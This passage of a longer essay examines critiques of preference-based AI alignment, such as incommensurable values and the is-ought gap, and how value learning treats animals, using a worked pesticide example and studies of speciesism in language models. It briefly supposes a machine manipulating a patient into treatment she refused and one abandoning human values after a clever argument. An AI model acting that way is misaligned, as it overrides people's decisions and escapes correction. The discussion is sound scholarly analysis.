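Some critics think these problems come from making preferences the target of learning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a list of preferences leaves out. For example, one participant might share onions out of kindness and another because the kitchen is unfair, and IRL could give both the same weight of 0.27. If both sides of the kitchen became equal, the first would presumably keep sharing and the second would stop. A machine that had learned only the weight couldn't predict this or determine whether helping was still appropriate.

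Their second objection is that some values may have no common scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If the two were exactly equal in value to her, an extra $1,000 a year for the music job should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent this, because if it assigned both careers the same number, it would assign music plus $1,000 a higher one. The Boltzmann formula obscures the problem by modeling her hesitation as a nearly equal choice with some randomness. If she is still torn after a $10,000 raise, the machine may infer that she hardly cares about money, although she would take the higher salary at once if the jobs were otherwise the same.

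Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, attributes this kind of objection to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that there is no correct exchange rate between values such as liberty and equality. Spizzirri points out that the machine in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. It therefore can't discover that this assumption is wrong.

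Spizzirri also relies on Hume's argument about "is" and "ought", which Armstrong and Mindermann compared to their own result. He goes further than they do, arguing that even a complete and accurate record of what everyone wants wouldn't show that a machine ought to provide it. His third argument is that capable machines change the world in which people formed their values. For instance, an assistant may understand "consent" to mean explicit approval, and then become so close to its users that they approve things they would once have refused.

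Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects on Kantian grounds. A patient may know she needs a treatment but refuse it because she fears the pain. Wright worries that a machine built to satisfy preferences would infer that she "really" wants the treatment and push or trick her into having it. If she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the machine would refrain, but it would still treat her decision as an obstacle to her overall good. Wright wants it to respect her refusal first and only then help her with her fear.

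### What defenders can reply

Russell's definition of a preference is broad enough to cover some of this, since it can include wanting to keep promises, live in a fair society or make one's own medical decisions. On this view, the machine that can't tell kindness from fairness needs a better list of features, one that includes whether the kitchen was fair. This is a good reply to the onion example, but it makes the inference harder because the machine must learn people's moral reasons as well as their tastes.

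Even when values are incommensurable, somebody has to choose. The woman will take one job or the other, and a hospital with one bed and two patients will admit one of them. Spizzirri concedes that a machine can keep several objectives separate without ranking them, but says it still has to pick a single action. A judge or a parent has to do the same. Berlin's argument is a reason for machines to leave such choices to the people concerned where they can, but it doesn't show that a machine forced to choose would do worse than a person.

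Hume's argument applies to every proposal for what a machine should do, including Wright's. Russell presents his first principle, that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, as a moral claim. He doesn't derive it from data about behavior, which he uses only to fill in the details. Spizzirri replies that this moves the gap between facts and values without closing it. That seems correct, but critics then need to show that the principle is wrong, and their best evidence is the girl who has learned not to want an education.

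Russell's most practical reply is that a machine could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides. He mainly wants to keep machines from accidentally wiping out humanity, and nearly everyone shares that preference.

Spizzirri regards continual updating as the most important reply, because a machine that keeps learning can keep up with a changing world. He thinks this reply is partly right, but argues that retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. He would prefer machines whose values develop through constant interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this is possible. Such a machine could also develop bad values, and its designers would need some standard to recognize them. He accepts that a fixed specification is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor.

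### Do written rules do better?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding AI systems to standards negotiated for their specific roles. Under such standards, a good medical assistant might tell a frightened patient the truth and accept her refusal, even if most people who rated its answers preferred comforting lies. Unlike a reward learned from watching people share onions, these standards can require more of a machine than people require of themselves.

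Berlin's objection still applies to a written constitution. Spizzirri notes that requiring a model to be helpful and harmless identifies the conflict between the two without resolving it. The model still has to learn some way of weighing them, which is then hidden in its neural network. Written terms such as "consent" can also go out of date. Hume's is-ought gap reappears in training, because the model learns which answers someone classified as following the rules and may not learn the reasons for those rules.

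Rules avoid the need to infer what people want from their behavior, at least until the machine has to apply a rule to a particular user. But negotiators can disagree as much as Ana and Ben, and they can lie about their preferences to get a better deal. Someone also has to decide who takes part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to include everyone with a stake in the outcome, but some of them, such as animals, can't negotiate.

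## A species people appear not to care about

Animals can't negotiate, write reward functions or rate chatbots. In nearly all the methods described so far, the machine gives weight to an animal only if some person's behavior shows concern for it, and people's behavior often shows very little. A machine that takes this behavior at face value can infer with high confidence that nobody minds what happens to a species, and then destroy it for a small gain.

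### Fifty buyers

Suppose a shop sells two pesticides that work equally well. The cheaper one costs 1 unit less and kills 100 animals of a local species, while the other kills none. Fifty people buy a pesticide, and all fifty choose the cheaper one. If a buyer values each animal's life at w units, the cheaper pesticide is better for her by 1 − 100w. With β = 5, the Boltzmann formula gives the chance that she buys it as

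P(cheaper) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(1 − 100w)))

The chance that all fifty buyers do so is this number raised to the fiftieth power.

| Value of each animal (w) | One buyer chooses the cheaper pesticide | All fifty do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 71% |
| 0.002 | 98.2% | 40% |
| 0.0044 | 94.3% | 5% |
| 0.006 | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | About one in a quadrillion |

Any weight above about 0.0044 gives this record a probability below 5%, so a machine that uses the usual statistical cutoff will rule those weights out. Suppose it then finds a project that would bring in 45 units but kill the last 10,000 animals of the species. Even at the highest weight it allows, the animals are worth only about 44 units, so the machine goes ahead with the project.

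Using the highest allowed weight favors the animals. If the machine had started with every weight between 0 and 0.01 equally likely, its average weight after seeing the purchases would be about 0.0015, and it would kill the last 10,000 animals for 16 units. Without a lower limit of zero, the estimate would be even lower. The purchases become more probable as w falls below zero, because buyers who enjoyed killing animals would be even less likely to pick the other pesticide by mistake. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng's indifferent driver appeared to like crashes.

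The result also depends on how reliable the machine thinks the buyers are. If it assumed they never made mistakes, it could conclude only that w is at most 0.01, so the last 10,000 animals could be worth as much as 100 units. With β at 5, buyers who valued each animal at 0.006 would have bought the more expensive pesticide about 12% of the time. Nobody bought it, which is evidence that they valued each animal at less than 0.006.

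Part of the trouble is that the machine's list of features has only one weight per animal, so the last 10,000 count at the same rate as any others. People who accept 100 deaths in a population of millions might be horrified by an extinction, but none of their purchases affected whether the species survived. Even if the machine had a separate feature for survival, it could learn nothing about that feature's weight from these fifty purchases.

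### What the purchases don't show

If nobody had told the buyers that the cheaper pesticide kills animals, they would choose it 99.3% of the time however much they cared. The record would then have a probability of 71% under every weight, so the machine would learn nothing from it.

The machine doesn't have to be sure that none of the buyers knew. If it gives that possibility even a 10% chance, the record has a probability of at least 7% whatever w is, so the 5% cutoff no longer rules out any value of w. If the machine started at 50–50 between a weight of 0 and a weight of 1, it still gives a weight of 1 a probability of 9% after the purchases. The expected value of the last 10,000 animals is then about 909 units, and the machine leaves them alone.

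The inference also fails if the buyers had no alternative. The more expensive pesticide may have been out of stock, or the buyers may not have been able to afford the extra unit. A person with only one option takes it with probability 1 under any reward, so a machine that wrongly models a second option repeats the mistake about the shopper and the flashy peanuts.

A subtler error arises when buyers would have supported a rule for everyone. Suppose each buyer values an animal at 0.002 units. If she switches pesticides on her own, it costs her 1 unit and saves 100 animals, which are worth 0.2 units to her, so she doesn't switch. A ban also costs her 1 unit, but it saves all 5,000 animals, which are worth 10 units to her. She can therefore consistently buy the cheaper pesticide and vote to ban it.

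In this case, the machine may estimate her weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The last 10,000 animals are worth only 20 units to her, but they are worth the same to each of the other buyers. A machine that works for all fifty buyers should kill the animals only if the gain exceeds 1,000 units.

### Unknown species and neglected species

Suppose a rare beetle lives in the same fields, and neither pesticide affects it. For each species, the machine initially assigns equal probability to weights of 0, 0.01 and 1. The purchases don't change these probabilities for the beetle, just as the training maps in Lavaland didn't change them for lava. For the other species, the purchases raise the probability of a zero weight to almost 100%.

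A machine that plans for the worst plausible reward will go to great lengths to protect 10,000 beetles, because they might be worth 10,000 units. It won't protect the other species, because every weight still plausible for them is close to zero. Its caution therefore helps species that people have never affected, but not the ones they harm every day. The machine will protect even the beetles only if it has a feature for them.

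Inferring preferences from the state of the world would make the problem worse. A robot that finds only 10,000 animals where there were once millions would treat the decline as further evidence that people didn't mind losing them.

Farm animals are the largest neglected group, and machines already optimize their living conditions. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) describes systems that detect illness in farmed animals early. The animals spend less time ill, but the lower risk of an outbreak also lets companies crowd more of them into each shed. These systems are optimized for the most production at the lowest cost, and an animal can grow or lay eggs while it suffers. Their objective omits suffering, as the delivery robot's omitted grass, so suffering affects it only by reducing output.

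### What Russell says about animals

Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences. According to Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Russell responds in *Human Compatible* that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that this might be enough once a machine less short-sighted than people makes the decisions. Russell also thinks it would be hard to justify building machines that care about animals directly, because they would then care about animals more than people do. Animals therefore count through human concern for them. If people give an animal's suffering a tenth of the weight the animal itself would give it, the machine will too.

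How much protection this gives depends on the evidence the machine learns from. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell says that human behavior includes everything people have done, written or filmed. That includes novels about horses and petitions against whaling as well as receipts for pesticide. A machine that learned from all of it would be much less likely to conclude that nobody minds an extinction, but it would still need a way to weigh petitions against purchases.

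The mathematics of the assistance game does not require the machine's partner to be a person. In the same interview, Russell describes that partner as a human or "any entity that wants a machine to do something good for it". A dog or a hen could fill that role in the equations, so leaving animals out is a moral choice that needs a moral defense.

### The case for counting animals directly

Critics think the defense fails. The philosopher Moret criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The machine's designers have to decide whose wishes to include, because the machine can't make that choice before it has values.

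Moret imagines a version that includes only men. After enough reflection, men might want women's interests to count equally. But they might not, and women would bear the consequences, so hardly anyone would accept this version. Moret argues that animals are in the same position when only humans are included, and that they face a greater risk because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and already cause farm animals immense suffering for the sake of taste. The men-only version would look even less safe if men had treated women that way.

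The scale of animal suffering could also be much larger than on Earth today. A civilization that spread to other planets might take wild animals with it or simulate them in huge numbers. Moret adds that animal suffering is easier to overlook than human suffering and can continue without anyone sustaining it, whereas people try to escape or resist.

Moret's alternative extends the process to all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences, including any future digital minds. It counts new beings only once they exist. Otherwise, the machine could plan to create billions of easily satisfied minds and then serve their wishes instead of everyone else's.

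Yudkowsky objects that the extrapolated wishes of animals could lead to results people would hate, and that including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included. Moret replies that although predators might want to hunt, the wishes of their prey would count too. He also points out that Yudkowsky includes young children and people who have never heard of AI, although they have no more say in the matter than animals do.

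Moret isn't sure that anyone should try this. A machine built to care about all minds might create a great many of them and then fail to recognize their suffering. A sign error like the one in Carey's example might also make it pursue the opposite of what they want. People who oppose the plan might react in a way that leaves animals worse off. These doubts don't undermine his narrower conclusion that there are strong reasons to include animals if it could be done successfully.

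In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021), Ziesche argues that machines could be better custodians of animals than people. People want meat, leather and land, so they have a stake in how animals are treated, and they know little about how to help wild animals.

AI ethics has so far paid little attention to nonhumans. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a 2021 survey of the field by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum. They found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI principles, or in 40 of 45 projects to build general AI. They call for valuing nonhumans for their own sake, but leave open how much an animal should count compared with a person. That omission matters for value learning because a machine making a decision about the last 10,000 animals needs a numerical weight for that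 comparison.

### Would people care more if they thought about it?

The most natural reply is that a machine should follow the preferences people would have if they were well informed, and that well-informed people would care a good deal about animals. The fifty buyers might have chosen differently if they had seen what the pesticide does.

This may well be true, but a machine can't learn it from the purchases. It would have to treat them as mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake. A designer could assume that buyers are callous because they are ignorant, but the same behavior also fits the assumption that people who sign petitions are showing off and that their shopping reveals what they really want.

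A different reply holds that human values are the only possible starting point. In the comments on *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book, one reader calls the first principle speciesist (discriminating by species). Another dislikes the phrase "human-compatible" for the same reason but answers that the idea of fairness has to come from somewhere, and that the place to look for it is in human brains. A machine would learn there what fairness requires, then study the brains of other species to learn how to treat them fairly. It wouldn't have to give every species an equal vote. If cats turned out to want to torture everyone forever, the machine could ignore that wish and still try to give cats good lives.

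This answer is convincing, but it contradicts the position it seems to support. If human ideas of fairness imply that animals matter in themselves, a machine that gives animals weight only to the extent that people care about them has learned those ideas incorrectly.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, cast doubt on both replies. They remark in passing that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". The record on animals is bad. Peter Singer published the best-known case against factory farming in 1975, but half a century of available information has not stopped people from slaughtering more than 70 billion farm animals a year. This is evidence against the reply but doesn't refute it, because the reply is about what people would want after careful reflection, and most shoppers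 have never thought carefully about how farm animals are treated.

Dale and Saad's main argument concerns where values come from. If you discovered that someone had once given you a pill that made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, you would no longer have a reason to believe it, though it might still be true. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values the same way. Natural selection favored attitudes that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. They cite François Jaquet, who argued in 2022 that people rank humans above other animals because of tribal instincts, and that the ranking is therefore unjustified.

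If Jaquet is right, reflection that starts from human values may preserve the bias. But sympathy for animals probably has an evolutionary origin too, perhaps in the instinct to look after infants, so the same kind of argument could undermine the case for protecting animals. Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial.

Dale and Saad also warn against letting a machine act on such arguments freely. A machine that discarded its preference for humans because it came from tribal instincts might also discard people's special concern for their friends and families. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) wouldn't prevent this, since a machine could learn human values correctly and then abandon them when it encountered a clever argument. Dale and Saad would rather have machines that revise their values too little, because people can correct that error later. This advice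 is sensible, but until people make that correction, the machine will treat animals roughly as people do now.

### What people say and what they buy

The gap between the buyer and the voter in the pesticide example also exists in real life. In 2018, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Shoppers could already buy cage-free eggs, but most eggs sold in the United States still came from caged hens.

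Surveys show a similar tension. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) uses a questionnaire that measures how far people agree with statements such as the claim that humans may use animals however they want. On its scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism, 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6. That is slightly below the midpoint, toward less speciesism, even though nearly all Americans buy meat.

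A machine could explain this by supposing that people exaggerate their concern in surveys, or that they care but don't think their own purchases matter. Some may also avoid thinking about how farms work. These explanations imply different weights, so a machine running a school's kitchens would act differently depending on which it accepted. A vote on a binding rule is probably better evidence than a survey answer, since voters know they will pay higher prices if it passes. It is also better evidence than a purchase of what they want everyone to do. But voters can be badly informed, and most species never appear on a ballot.

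### What language models have learned about animals

Language models might fill the gap, because their training data includes what people write about animals as well as what people buy. In 2022, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that image recognition systems, language models and recommender systems had all learned speciesist patterns from their training data. Hagendorff also co-wrote the 2025 study, which tested newer language models in several ways.

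Its main test is a set of 1,003 remarks such as a customer might make in praise of a pigskin jacket or goose liver. Seventeen models had to say whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, they classified 86% as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They condemned fur most often and meat least often:

| Use of animals | Share of remarks judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Fur | 49% |
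| Hunting | 38% |
| Leather | 30% |
| Meat | 28% |

These figures measure how often a model shares the researchers' moral view, and many people see nothing wrong with leather boots. But the order is informative because it closely follows Western custom. More capable models weren't consistently better at recognizing speciesism or more inclined to condemn it.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave the speciesism questionnaire to seven models, which scored between 1.8 and 3.3, all below the human average. But when choosing which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children had shown. In another dilemma, either a human or a chimpanzee could receive a medicine. When the two had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, while people chose the human. When the chimpanzee had greater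 mental abilities, five of the seven models chose it.

The researchers' tentative explanation is that the models give more weight to mental ability than to species. If so, they may give little weight to animals that people consider stupid, such as fish. Mentioning ability in the question may also have increased its weight in the models' answers, and their training data probably included these questionnaires.

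In a third test, which was closer to ordinary use, the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models complied about 59% of the time on average when the animals were pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time when they were cats, dogs and dolphins.

More recent evidence is informal. When the Nautilus writers asked chatbots in October 2023 about a farmer who poisons a neighbor's fish farm, GPT-4 didn't mention the fish as victims. In November 2025, ChatGPT listed the fish's suffering and death among the ethical issues. Asked for the ten most pressing ethical issues in the world, GPT-5.1 included animal welfare in six of ten answers, but never among the top three. The chatbots still gave recipes for any animal except cats and dogs. Developers have released several generations of models since these tests, so the exact figures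 are out of date.

With this kind of knowledge, a machine could guess that people want whales to survive even if its own data contained no choices that affected whales. The knowledge would help much less with chickens, because the text that a model learns from comes from the same societies that buy them. If that text and a shop's receipts both imply that chickens hardly matter, the machine shouldn't treat the text as independent confirmation.

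### Learning from the animals themselves

A machine could avoid adopting people's indifference to a species by inferring what the animals want from what they do. Ziesche proposes giving it raw data from animal welfare science without people's conclusions. The data include movements recorded by camera traps and satellites, body temperatures from implanted chips, stress hormones and facial expressions. Behavior shows what an animal works to get and what it avoids, and IRL is one method that could infer a reward function from it.

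Animals present all the difficulties that people do. A hen in a cage makes few choices, so her behavior is weak evidence of whether she would like to go outside. Animals also make mistakes, such as eating bait, and a machine can't ask them about it afterward. Ziesche suggests that machines may eventually learn to communicate with some species, and that brain measurements would be better evidence than behavior. He admits that the science isn't advanced enough yet.

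The scale is harder to find for animals than for people. If a hen pushes as hard against a weighted door to reach a nest as she does to reach food after six hours without any, the nest matters to her about as much as the food. But this doesn't give an exchange rate between her hunger and the 1 unit that a buyer saves on pesticide. Someone has to set that rate, and the result is very sensitive to the choice because there are so many animals. If a field contains 10 million insects and the machine gives each a weight of 0.001, their interests come to 10,000 units. *Moral value for sentient animals* argues that giving every sentient animal moral weight is extremely hard to do without ending in human extinction, mass extinctions of animals or ecological collapse.

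Animals' preferences about extinction are hard to infer from their behavior. A deer that runs from a wolf shows that it wants to stay alive, but no deer has ever made a choice about the survival of deer. Ziesche assumes that every species prefers self-preservation. This extends an assumption about individuals to a group, though what is good for the group can be bad for some of its members. Killing some deer might save the rest from starvation, or save a rare plant. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* asks whether wildlife managers should use sterilization instead of killing, and how much well-being or protection from extinction is worth giving up so that animals can maintain themselves. Observing the animals can inform these decisions but isn't enough to settle them.

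### Rules, and a pause before the last ten thousand

A written protection applies whatever weights a machine infers from behavior. Ziesche proposes that people directly instruct machines to conserve endangered species, because extinctions now occur up to 1,000 times faster than normal and there may not be time to learn what each species wants. Such a rule would have stopped the machine in the pesticide example.

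Rules have gaps, however. If the rule requires at least 1,000 animals to survive, the machine can still kill 9,000. A ban on extinction would do nothing for chickens, which are in no danger of dying out. Laws against cruelty cover individual animals, but legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. The Nautilus article points out that the United Kingdom's Animal Welfare Act makes it an offense for "a person" to neglect an animal, so a fully automated farm might leave nobody responsible. Protections may also never make it into the rules. A draft of the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI mentioned harm to animals, but according to Ziesche, the final version left it out.

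A more general safeguard is for machines to check what people want before doing anything irreversible. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% chance that people don't care about the species and a 1% chance that its survival is worth 1,000 units to them. Killing the last 10,000 animals for 45 units has an average value of 45 − 10 = 35. If the machine can spend 5 units to find out what people want and then decide, the average value is 0.99 × 45 − 5, or about 39.6. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that people care is above about 0.5%.

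If the machine treated its model of the buyers as certainly correct, the fifty purchases would push that chance far below 0.5%. It would then have no reason to ask, and it would give the loss of the species almost no weight, even though the loss is irreversible. So designers should keep the machine uncertain about whether the buyers knew, had a choice or would have supported a ban. They could also set a minimum probability of serious regret for any action that can't be undone, and shopping data could not lower the machine's estimate below it. They would have to choose that minimum themselves, and if they set it too high, the machine would ask permission even for trivial actions such as mowing a lawn.

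Asking people protects only the species that people turn out to care about. Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral and factual outlooks, which may act only when its members largely agree. They designed it to stop a persuasive argument from leading a single powerful machine into catastrophe, but it could also protect animals. If one member valued animals for their own sake and the rules required unanimity, its vote would be enough to save the last 10,000.

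Dale and Saad concede that the idea loses much of its appeal where even a temporary failure to act is dangerous. This can be true for endangered species. If a disease were killing the last 10,000 animals of a species, a parliament that needed everyone's agreement to vaccinate them might not reach it before they all died.
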